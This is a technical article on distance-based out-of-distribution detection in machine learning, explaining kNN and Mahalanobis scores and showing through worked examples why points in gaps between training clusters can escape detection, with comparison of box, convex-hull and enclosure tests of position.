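# Inside and outside out-of-distribution inputs: why distance-based detectors can miss points between training clusters

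## Out-of-distribution inputs and how distance is used to detect them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. An input that does is in-distribution (ID). The training distribution is the whole population of cases from which the training set was sampled, with common and rare cases in their true proportions. A model fits its predictions to the training set, so its performance on any other input is uncertain.

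A standard classifier assigns every input one of its labels. It divides a total probability of one among them, so a classifier of cats and dogs labels a photograph of a house "cat" or "dog", and the probability may be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a separate test that flags such inputs. In a vehicle or a robot, a flag can bring in a human or trigger a safe fallback (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*).

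Researchers do not all define "OOD" the same way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability falls in a region where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers, they use labels to decide what is OOD. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, which include dogs but not apples or mountains, so a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while a blurry picture of a dog is in-distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook for students at Groningen, uses the term more broadly, so a dog that looks very different from the training dogs is also OOD, whatever its label. The broader usage is better suited to studying gaps between training examples,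 because an input that falls in a gap may well have a familiar label.

### Embeddings, scores and thresholds

Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel, so image detectors usually measure distance between embeddings. An embedding is the vector a trained network uses to represent an input, normally taken from the layer just before the one that produces the labels. In ResNet-18, a common network, the embedding has 512 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

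Training pushes images of the same class towards each other in this space, forming clusters of nearby points with sparse or empty space around them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the embeddings of CIFAR-10 test images in two dimensions and saw ten clearly separate groups, one per class. Flattening a high-dimensional space distorts distances, so the width of the gaps in the plot means little. Clusters and classes need not match, since a class with two very different kinds of member can form two clusters.

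A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The score is a single number that should be high for unfamiliar inputs, and the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means familiar, but the method is otherwise the same. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by scoring a batch of ID inputs and setting it so that 95% of them score below it. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody can list in advance every input a model might receive. It also means that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of ID inputs.

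Two metrics measure how well a score separates OOD points from ID points. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD point scores higher than a random ID point. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD points that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID points, so lower is better.

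For example, suppose five ID points score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and five OOD points score 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The OOD point scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs, so AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The two exceptions pair the ID point at 0.9 with the OOD points at 0.6 and 0.8. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID points, which here means all five, so it must sit just above 0.9. Two of the five OOD points fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%.

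So a score can be excellent on one measure and mediocre on the other, even with real data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the confidence-based score of Hendrycks and Gimpel on a CIFAR-10 network, using crops of other photographs as the OOD set. AUROC was 95.3%, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

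Both figures are also averages over the OOD points the tester chose. Suppose that in the ten-point example the OOD points at 0.6 and 0.8 lie between two training clusters and the other three OOD points lie far beyond them. The detector then misses both points between the clusters and catches all three outside, but the pooled AUROC of 0.92 doesn't show this difference.

The name FPR95 can be misleading because papers differ on which class is "positive". Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 changes. If OOD is positive, FPR95 read literally is the share of ID points flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD points. On the ten scores above, that is 20% instead of 40%.

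### Two distance scores

The kNN distance (k nearest neighbours) is the distance from a test point to its $k$-th closest training point. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows. They pass every training image through the network, scale each embedding to length one and store it. They do the same with the test image, giving a vector $z^*$, and sort the stored vectors by their distance from it. The score is

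$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th vector in the sorted list. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image would make everything around it count as familiar. A larger $k$ requires company: Sun and colleagues settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Other authors average the distances to the $k$ closest points instead of taking the last one. Either way the score makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters.

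The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored training points with a summary of them. It is the distance from a mean, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the data vary in each direction and which features vary together. If the data have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation between the two, a point 3 units from the mean along the first axis is at distance 1 and a point 3 units away along the second is at distance 6. The formula can run with one mean for the whole training set. Lee and colleagues instead compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all classes share, and score an input by its squared distance to the closest class:

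$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c),$$

with $f(x)$ the embedding. (They write it with a minus sign, as a confidence.) The derivation assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, that is, a multidimensional bell curve. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the embeddings of their own network and found that the classes did not have that shape.

Whether kNN or Mahalanobis distance works better depends on the data and on how the embeddings are prepared. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.15% for kNN distance and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance across five OOD sets. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 9.24% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 27.97% for kNN, but 83.50% of photographs of places, compared with 47.84% for kNN. Later, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reported that first scaling the embeddings to a common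 length, as Sun and colleagues do for kNN, is enough to make Mahalanobis distance outperform kNN in every case tested. The comparison is not settled, but this matters little here because both scores assume that OOD inputs lie relatively far from ID data, an assumption Sun and colleagues state for distance-based methods in general.

### Gap points and outside points

An input can be unlike the training data because it falls in a gap between training examples or because it lies outside their range. For example, a dog-and-cat classifier might be trained on only two breeds of dog, chihuahuas and great danes. A photograph of a beagle would be unfamiliar, but a beagle's size and build fall between those of the two breeds. A photograph of a horse would also be unfamiliar, but a horse is larger than any dog in the training set. Valdenegro-Toro describes gaps of the first kind as "holes" in the training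 set and gives missing breeds as an example of a cause.

An OOD point is a gap point if it lies between training clusters and an outside point if it lies beyond the training data on some side. OpenOOD's formal definition covers both, because regions where the training distribution has almost no probability can be in the middle of the data or at its edge.

An input can lie between two classes in one space but not in another. The beagle lies between the two breeds in size, but whether its embedding lies between their clusters depends on which features the network has learned. The embedding might land in the gap or well inside one of the clusters. If it lands inside a cluster, no distance measured on the embeddings can pick it out. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) makes the general point that a detector fails on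 an OOD input when the classifier's features place it among the ID classes.

The names "inside" and "outside" OOD come from Lazebnik's 2024 preprint *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, which he revised in August 2025 and published in the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics* as *Introducing “Inside” out of distribution* (2026). Lazebnik gives formal definitions, runs experiments on synthetic data, and illustrates the idea with men's heights. A researcher collects data only in Bolivia, where the average is 163.0 cm, and in the Netherlands, where it is 183.8 cm, and then applies the resulting model to countries with averages in between. The example shows clearly where a gap would lie, but this gap would not be empty. With standard deviations of 5.5 and 7.1 cm, a man of 173 cm is less than two standard deviations from either average, so both samples would contain men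 of his height. For the gap to be empty, the clusters must be narrow compared with the distance between them.

Lazebnik writes that earlier work treated OOD inputs mainly as outliers and ignored points surrounded by training data. This fairly describes where most of the attention went, but such points were already known. Chemists had met them in models that predict a substance's properties from its structure. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) compared ways of deciding which molecules such a model can handle. Two simple methods check whether each feature lies within its training range, or whether the molecule lies in the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. They warned that both methods overlook "empty regions" within the training data. In regression, where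 a model predicts a number, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether error bars widen between two separated clusters of training inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a related case in autonomous driving, where a rare traffic sign belongs to the conditions a car was built for but hardly appears in its training images. They use "inside" to mean inside the intended operating conditions, which is not quite the same as between clusters.

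The word "interpolation" can mislead too. Lazebnik also calls gap points "interpolatory", but Valdenegro-Toro uses "interpolation" for inputs similar to the training data, where he expects a model to do well. By his usage, a gap point is not interpolation.

### Near and far are a different matter

Most OOD benchmarks sort their test sets into "near" and "far". For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near because they also contain pictures of specific objects, and count digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for them to sort the test sets by meaning, so they classed the sets that existing detectors found harder as near. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) uses the same grouping.

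Near and far describe how different an input is from the training data, while inside and outside describe where it lies. These two distinctions are independent. For example, suppose the dogs in the training data weigh either 2 to 4 kg or 50 to 70 kg.

| | Between the two groups (gap) | Beyond both groups (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | A 5 kg dog, 1 kg from the closest training weight | A 72 kg dog, 2 kg from the closest training weight |
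| **Far** | A 27 kg dog, 23 kg from the closest training weight | A 500 kg horse, 430 kg from the closest training weight |

A benchmark that reports only near and far results combines inside and outside inputs. A reader can't tell from them whether the embedding of a CIFAR-100 apple falls between the clusters for birds and trucks or outside all ten training clusters.

An animal in the gap can be at most 23 kg from the nearest training weight, which is half the width of the gap, whereas an outside animal can be as far away as its weight allows. A detector with its threshold at 25 kg would therefore flag the horse and accept every animal in the gap.

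## What it means for a point to lie between training clusters

A point's distance from the training data doesn't determine whether it lies between training clusters. For example, suppose the training data form two clusters in the plane, discs of radius 1 with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The points (5, 5) and (15, 15) are both about 6.07 from the edge of the nearest cluster, but (5, 5) is halfway between the clusters and (15, 15) is beyond the second.

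A gap point must be far from the training data and have training data on opposite sides of it. Distance scores measure only the first condition. Several tests exist for the second, and they can disagree when the data have more than one feature.

### Lazebnik's definitions

Lazebnik checks position one feature at a time. Let $f_i$ be the training values of feature $i$, and let $O$ be any rule that decides whether a single value is OOD with respect to them (his experiments use a nearest-neighbour rule). A test point with value $x_i$ on that feature is then

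- inside OOD (Definition 1) if $O$ flags $x_i$ and there are training values $v_1, v_2 \in f_i$ with $v_1 < x_i < v_2$;
- outside OOD (Definition 2) if $O$ flags $x_i$ and no such pair exists.

If $O$ doesn't flag the value, the label is "no". Repeating this for all $n$ features gives the point a profile in $\{\text{no}, \text{inside}, \text{outside}\}^n$. With ten features, there are 59,049 possible profiles. Lazebnik counts only how many features carry each label, which reduces these to 66 combinations.

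A suitable pair exists exactly when $x_i$ lies between the smallest and largest training values, so a program can check position by storing only two numbers per feature. But Lazebnik points out that a single outlier can make the check unreliable. Suppose 999 of 1,000 training values lie between 0 and 1 and the last is a huge number $M$. A test value of 10 counts as inside OOD because it is less than $M$, even though nearly all the training values are below it.

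His repair, Definition 3, requires two disjoint subsets of the training data, $D_l$ and $D_r$, such that $x$ is OOD with respect to each and lies above some value in $D_l$ and below some value in $D_r$. (The printed definition has "outside" where the surrounding text means "inside".) This doesn't solve the problem. If $D_l$ is the 999 ordinary values and $D_r$ is $M$ alone, 10 is still inside OOD, unless $O$ needs more than one training value to work. A minimum size for the subsets wouldn't help, since $D_r$ could then consist of $M$ and a few of the ordinary values.

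The formula also allows the subsets to leave data out. Suppose 1,000 training values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $O$ flags anything more than 0.1 from the nearest value. If $D_l$ holds the values below 0.2 and $D_r$ those above 0.8, then 0.5 counts as inside OOD, although it has training values right next to it. Lazebnik writes of a "division" of the dataset, so he probably means the subsets to cover all of it, which would fix this second fault. A simple fix for the first is to require a minimum number of training values, say ten, on each side of $x_i$. The value 10 has only one training value above it, so it would become an outside point.

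Lazebnik uses Definition 1 in his experiments, on the grounds that his synthetic data contain no such outliers.

### A space between two averages need not be empty

Lazebnik's example of Bolivian and Dutch men meets the position condition of Definition 1 but not the distance condition, because both samples contain men of in-between height. If heights follow a bell curve in each country and the researcher measures 1,000 men in each, about 60 of the 2,000 men will be within 1 cm of 173.4 cm, the midpoint between the two averages. The combined density there is only 43% of its value at the Bolivian average, but a new man of 173.4 cm would still have many close neighbours, so no sensible rule would flag him.

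The averages of the two samples are 20.8 cm apart, which is too close for the samples to separate. If each sample's range extends three standard deviations either side of its average, the averages would have to be more than 3 × (5.5 + 7.1) = 37.8 cm apart to leave a gap between the ranges.

There may still be an empty gap elsewhere in the example. Lazebnik's imagined model predicts height, so height is its output, and he doesn't say what the inputs are. If one of them is average national income, two countries supply just two values, and everything between them is empty. The model could then face a real gap for most other countries, even though it has seen men of every ordinary height. (The Bolivian figure is itself only illustrative, since the study that Lazebnik cites for it is about women.)

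### Box, hull and enclosure

With one feature, "between" has an obvious meaning. With two or more, there are at least three ways to define it.

The box is the region where every feature lies within its training range. For the two discs, it runs from −1 to 11 on both axes. Apart from values exactly at the edge, a point is in the box when no feature in its profile could be "outside".

The convex hull is smaller. A point $x$ belongs to it if some weighted average of the training points equals $x$:

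$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses linear programming to check whether a point is inside the hull. If no suitable weights exist, the point is outside. For the two discs, the hull is a corridor two units wide along the diagonal from one disc to the other.

Neither region excludes the clusters themselves, so both also need a distance test. Enclosure by clusters excludes them by requiring a point to lie in the hull of all the data but outside the hull of each cluster. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) uses the second condition. It gives each class its own hull and measures how far an input is from the nearest one, so (5, 5) scores 6.07 even though it lies in the hull of the whole training set. Enclosure also handles Lazebnik's outlier, provided that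 one stray value doesn't count as a cluster.

The table compares the tests on four points. For the profile, $O$ flags any value more than 0.5 from the nearest training value.

| Point | Distance to nearest cluster | Lazebnik's profile | In the box | In the hull | Enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no, no | yes | yes | no |
| (5, 5) | 6.07 | inside, inside | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 10) | 9.00 | no, no | yes | no | no |
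| (12, 12) | 1.83 | outside, outside | no | no | no |

The difficult case is (0, 10). It is further from the data than any other point in the table, yet it has the same profile as a point at the centre of a cluster. Its first coordinate is typical of one cluster and its second is typical of the other, so only the combination is unusual. If the features were height and weight and the clusters were toddlers and adults, this would be a person with a toddler's height and an adult's weight.

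The box and the hull differ here because a point needs training data in more directions to be in the hull. A point is in the box if there is training data on both sides of it along each axis, which is four directions in the plane and $2d$ in $d$ dimensions. To be in the hull, it needs training data on both sides of every line through it, or every hyperplane in higher dimensions. The point (0, 10) has data to its left and right, above and below, so it is in the box. But both clusters lie on the same side of the line through it parallel to the diagonal, so it is outside the hull.

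The box therefore depends on the choice of axes. If we measure the same data along the diagonal and across it, (0, 10) becomes 7.07 along and 7.07 across. The training data extend only from −1 to 1 in the second direction, so the profile changes from "no, no" to "inside, outside" even though the data and the point haven't moved. Rotating the axes does not change the hull.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives cases like (0, 10) a separate category. He calls a prediction interpolation if the new point is in the hull, extrapolation if it is outside the hull but still in the flat space that the data span, and hyperpolation if it is outside that space. If each disc shrinks to a single point, the data span only the diagonal line, so (5, 5) requires interpolation, (12, 12) extrapolation and (0, 10) hyperpolation. A two-way split into inside and outside the hull groups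 (12, 12) with (0, 10), even though only (12, 12) lies along the direction in which the data vary.

The hull has a weakness of its own, which is that it can be too strict. The point (4, 6) is 1.41 from the diagonal, so it lies just outside the corridor, and enclosure excludes it too. Most people would still say that it is between the clusters. A less strict method is to locate the point along the line that joins the two centres $a$ and $b$:

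$$t = \frac{(x-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\lVert b-a\rVert^2}.$$

A point is level with the first centre when $t$ is 0 and with the second when $t$ is 1. Its distance from the line is measured separately. The points (5, 5), (4, 6) and (0, 10) all have $t$ = 0.5, but their distances from the line are 0, 1.41 and 7.07. The point (12, 12) has $t$ = 1.2, which puts it past the second centre. On this view, being between two clusters is a matter of degree, whereas the hull has a sharp boundary at a distance of 1. Being equally far from both clusters isn't enough to be between them, because (0, 10) and points much further out are also equally far from both.

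### What happens as the number of features grows

Image embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and there the tests disagree on almost every point.

For the box, the calculation is short. Suppose that $N$ training values and one new value of a feature come independently from the same continuous distribution. The new value is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, and it is out of range only if it comes first or last. It is therefore within range with probability $(N-1)/(N+1)$. With $d$ independent features, the new point is in the box with probability

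$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^{d}.$$

For $N = 1000$ and $d = 100$ this is 0.82, so the box wrongly excludes 18% of ID points. With 50,000 training points it excludes 0.4%. The box generally contains nearly all ID points when there are many more training points than features.

The box also contains a lot of empty space. If the two clusters are at (0, …, 0) and (10, …, 10) in $d$ dimensions, every point whose coordinates mix zeros and tens is normal on each feature taken alone but lies in neither cluster. There are $2^d - 2$ such points, which is 2 in the plane, 1,022 with ten features and about $10^{30}$ with a hundred.

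The hull has the opposite problem, because it excludes nearly everything, including new ID points. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, 1992) derives how many random points the hull needs to fill a cube when the features are independent and uniform. The threshold is about $2.136^d$. As $d$ grows, the hull's share of the cube's volume tends to zero with clearly fewer points and to one with clearly more. For $d = 100$, the threshold is roughly $10^{33}$ points, whereas the box needs only 1,000 points to include 82% of new points from the same distribution.

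In many dimensions, most of the volume lies near the surface, which is why the hull needs so many training points to contain a new one. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. A typical new point is therefore close to the edge, and only a thin slice of the ball lies beyond it. If that slice contains no training point, the new point is outside the hull.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this geometry in a wider argument about deep learning. They quote a theorem, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi, about points spread uniformly over a $d$-dimensional ball. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of $N$ others tends to one as $d$ grows if $N > 2^{d/2}/d$, and to zero if $N$ is smaller. For $d = 100$ the threshold would be about $10^{13}$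 points.

That threshold is far too low. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that with

$$N = \left(\frac{d}{2c}\right)^{d/2}$$

points, the hull's expected share of the ball tends to $e^{-c}$. Setting that share to one half gives about $10^{93}$ points for $d = 100$. A number near $2^{d/2}$ answers a different question, namely how many points one can draw before any of them is likely to fall in the hull of the others. The correction strengthens the case that Balestriero and colleagues were making, since it means that a new point is even less likely to be in the hull than they thought.

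Their measurements on real images don't depend on the theorem. They took embeddings of 512 numbers from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, kept 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
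| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These are ordinary test images, so a good test of position should place nearly all of them within the training data. The hull test fails to do this even with only 30 of the 512 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* explains that the test becomes useless when there are fewer training points than dimensions, because the training points then lie in a flat subspace and a new point almost never falls exactly in it.

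### The dispute over interpolation

Many researchers had assumed that neural networks work well because they interpolate, and fail when they have to extrapolate. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that with more than 100 dimensions interpolation "almost surely never happens", so whether a point is in the hull can't explain why networks do well on new data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar point in an appendix. In a blog post, Ruis (2021) takes the lesson to be that people shouldn't use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in this sense when discussing generalisation.

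The number of training points needed to keep new points in the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. That dimension can be high even when the data vary in only a few ways. Photographs of one object from different angles, for example, form a curve in pixel space, and a curve can wind through many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that data may vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests, by generating data along such a curve. The number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace of fixed dimension.

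Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this is a reason to measure along the curve. For example, if a quarter circle has a training point at each end, every other point on it lies between the two along the arc, but none lies on the straight segment joining them, which is their entire convex hull.

To test the idea on real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 numbers. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to do as well with the reconstruction as with the original. In these small spaces, nearly all test images lay in the hull of the training images, compared with about half when the autoencoder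 used 16 numbers.

The two sets of results are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues also found at least 90% of test images in the hull when they kept ten dimensions of the trained network's embeddings, and in both papers the share falls as dimensions are added. The papers disagree about the right space to measure in. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges both accounts "probably right" because most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie, but are extrapolation by the hull definition.

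Compression can also make a point appear to lie between others when it doesn't in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. With every method, some corners appeared to lie among the others. A point that looks surrounded in a compressed space, or in a two-dimensional plot, may therefore be outside the hull in the original space.

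A second experiment by Bonnasse-Gahot is more useful for OOD detection than the dispute itself. About half of the test images were in the hull in the 16-dimensional space, so he could compare how well being in the hull and distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance was the better predictor. Images in the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images outside the hull but near the training data were usually classified correctly. The effect of being in the hull was inconsistent across networks. Some results for the simplest CIFAR-10 networks, which classified poorly, didn't fit the pattern. He tested only ordinary images from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how networks treat gap points. But it suggests that a gap point is risky because it is far from the data,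 and that having data around it is little protection.

People who use the hull in practice often assume it gives that protection. In constraint learning, an optimiser searches for the best decision using a model fitted to data, and researchers may confine the search to the hull of the training points to keep the model reliable. In materials science, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the hull as one way to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs, and warns that in many dimensions it labels most points OOD. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues for the same concern and describes an enlarged hull. Enlarging the hull reduces false alarms at the edge but does not exclude the gaps between clusters. The hull of the two discs already contains (5, 5), so an optimiser could choose that point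 however small the margin.

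## How a nearest-neighbour test sorts points into in-distribution, gap and outside

Sorting a point into in-distribution, gap or outside takes two tests, one for distance and one for position. The distance test compares the point's kNN distance with a threshold $t$. If the distance is $t$ or less, the point counts as in-distribution. If it is greater, a position test, such as the hull or enclosure test, labels the point as gap or outside. Lazebnik's definitions combine the same two tests, one feature at a time. Most detectors run only the distance test and report ID or OOD.

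For example, suppose ID points can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, and the training set has a point every 0.1 in both ranges. That makes 22 training points in two clusters, with a gap of width 2 between them. Let $k = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the spacing within each cluster.

| Point | Distance to nearest training point | Training points below | Training points above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
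| 0.55 | 0.05 | 6 | 16 | ID |
| 1.08 | 0.08 | 11 | 11 | ID (wrong) |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 11 | 11 | gap |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 22 | 0 | outside |

The points 2.0 and 5.0 are equally far from the data, so no distance threshold can separate them, but the counts of training points on each side can. The test still needs the distance because 0.55, like 2.0, has training points on both sides.

The point 1.08 is in the gap, but the distance test accepts it because it is so close to the first cluster. The position test, which sorts OOD points into gap and outside, runs only on points that the distance test has flagged, so it can't catch this point or any other that the distance test missed.

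With some detectors, a user can tell whether a flagged point lies in a gap or outside all the clusters without running a second test. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values and flags values that end up alone after few splits. Davis (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomalous Data Space Specification*, converted such a forest into a list of the ranges it flags, so with one feature a user can see whether a range lies between clusters. Davis generated 5,000 values, about 99% of them between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, and the rest elsewhere between −1.5 and 1.5. In 14 of the 15 runs listed in the paper, the forest flagged 58% to 86% of the gap between −0.5 and 0.5. In the other run it flagged none of the gap.

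Davis's gap contained some of the anomalous values. A gap with no training values is harder for this method, because each value there ends up in the same final partition as the edge of one of the clusters and so gets the same score as an ordinary training value.

### Why a gap limits the distance

Suppose a gap of width $w$ begins at $a$. A point in it at $a+u$ is $u$ from one cluster and $w-u$ from the other, so its distance to the nearest training point is

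$$r_1(a+u) = \min(u,\; w-u) \le \frac{w}{2}.$$

The distance is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals $w/2$. A point that lies $u$ beyond the last training point is at distance $u$, which has no upper limit.

A detector with threshold $t$ therefore accepts every point in a gap of width $2t$ or less. In a wider gap it accepts a strip of width $t$ at each edge and flags the rest. In the example, the result depends on the threshold as follows.

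| Threshold | Flagged part of the gap | Share of the gap flagged | Outside points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 90% | below −0.1 and above 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 50% | below −0.5 and above 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 10% | below −0.9 and above 4.9 |
| 1.0 | none | 0% | below −1 and above 5 |

A higher threshold only moves the outer boundary further out, whereas it can remove the gap altogether.

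With more than one feature, the limit of $w/2$ is exact only on the shortest line between two clusters. In the earlier example of two discs in the plane, (5, 5) is 6.07 from the nearest disc, but (0, 10), which is in the box but not in the hull, is 9.00 away. The distance to the nearest training point is still limited, because the box and the hull are both finite regions. If a ball of radius $R$ contains all the training data, no point in the hull is more than $R$ from its nearest training point. By Jung's theorem, there is always such a ball with $R$ less than 0.71 times the greatest distance between two training points, however many features there are.

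### The accepted region is a union of balls

With $k = 1$, the detector accepts every point within $t$ of at least one training point. The accepted region is therefore

$$A_t = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B(x_i, t),$$

where $B(x_i, t)$ is the ball of radius $t$ around the training point $x_i$. On a line, a ball is just an interval. Devroye and Wise proposed this union in 1980 as an estimate of a distribution's support, which is roughly the region where the distribution can produce points. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) describes it as a simple and natural estimator.

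In the example, balls of radius 0.04 don't touch, so the region consists of 22 separate intervals and the detector rejects many ordinary ID points. At a radius of 0.05, the balls within each cluster meet, and the region becomes two intervals with the gap between them. At a radius of 1.0, the balls around the training points 1.0 and 3.0 meet at 2.0, which closes the gap and makes the region a single interval from −1 to 5.

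A useful threshold for this data is therefore at least 0.05 and less than 1.0. In general, if neighbouring training points within a cluster are up to $s$ apart and the gap between clusters is $w$ wide, the threshold must be at least $s/2$ to accept the whole cluster and less than $w/2$ to reject points in the middle of the gap. If $w$ is no larger than $s$, no threshold does both.

The boundary of the region shows which gaps remain open. Aaron, Cholaquidis and Cuevas (2017), in *Detection of low dimensionality and data denoising via set estimation techniques*, call a ball a boundary ball if part of its surface lies on the boundary of the union. At a radius of 0.1, the boundary balls in the example are those around 0, 1, 3 and 4. At 1.0, only those around 0 and 4 are boundary balls. The balls around 1 and 3 are no longer on the boundary, so the detector's accepted region no longer shows the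 gap between them. This check is easy on a line, but *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) notes that finding boundary points this way does not seem computationally feasible in higher dimensions.

Collecting more training data doesn't reopen a closed gap unless the threshold also falls. With $t = 1.0$, a million training points in the same two clusters would leave the whole gap accepted. Devroye and Wise's convergence result accordingly lets the radius $t_n$ shrink as the number of training points $n$ grows. As *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* states it, the estimate converges to the true support if

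$$t_n \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad t_n \gg n^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The quantity $n^{-1/d}$ is roughly the spacing between $n$ points that fill a region of fixed size, so the second condition keeps the balls large enough to overlap within a cluster. Halving the spacing takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is twice as much on a line but 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions.

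The paper measures convergence by the ID probability of the region where the estimate and the true support differ. A gap has no ID probability, so this error could fall to zero even if the test still accepted every point in the gap. The test starts rejecting points there only because $t_n$ eventually falls below $w/2$.

Counting gaps is harder still. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) uses the number of separate pieces of the support that a straight line crosses, which is one more than the number of gaps along it. According to the paper, counting the pieces in the union of balls doesn't generally converge to the right number, even as the radius shrinks. The union has a bumpy edge, and a line that grazes it can go in and out several times.

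### Lazebnik's threshold

Lazebnik sets the threshold for his nearest-neighbour rule to the diameter of the largest cluster found by X-means, a version of k-means that determines the number of clusters automatically. A sample counts as OOD if its average distance exceeds this threshold. He argues that the method can find gap points because a sample can lie between two clusters and still be too far from both to belong to either.

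This is true only if the gap is wide enough. Suppose X-means finds the two clusters in the example. Both have a diameter of 1, so the threshold is 1.0. With $k = 1$, the detector accepts everything from −1 to 5, including the whole gap. It flags only outside points, such as 6.0, which is 2.0 from the nearest training point. In general, with $k = 1$, the detector flags points in a gap only if the gap is more than twice as wide as the largest cluster.

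Many of the gaps in his data may be narrower than that. Each feature has two ranges of allowed values, and he picks their four endpoints at random. If the endpoints were independent and uniform, only one gap in six would be more than twice as wide as the longer range. He picks them from a mixture of distributions, so the true share will differ.

X-means can also split a range into several clusters, which lowers the threshold. If it split each cluster in the example into two halves, each about 0.5 in diameter, the detector would flag the middle half of the gap. So the threshold depends on how the clustering algorithm divides the data, even though the gap is the same.

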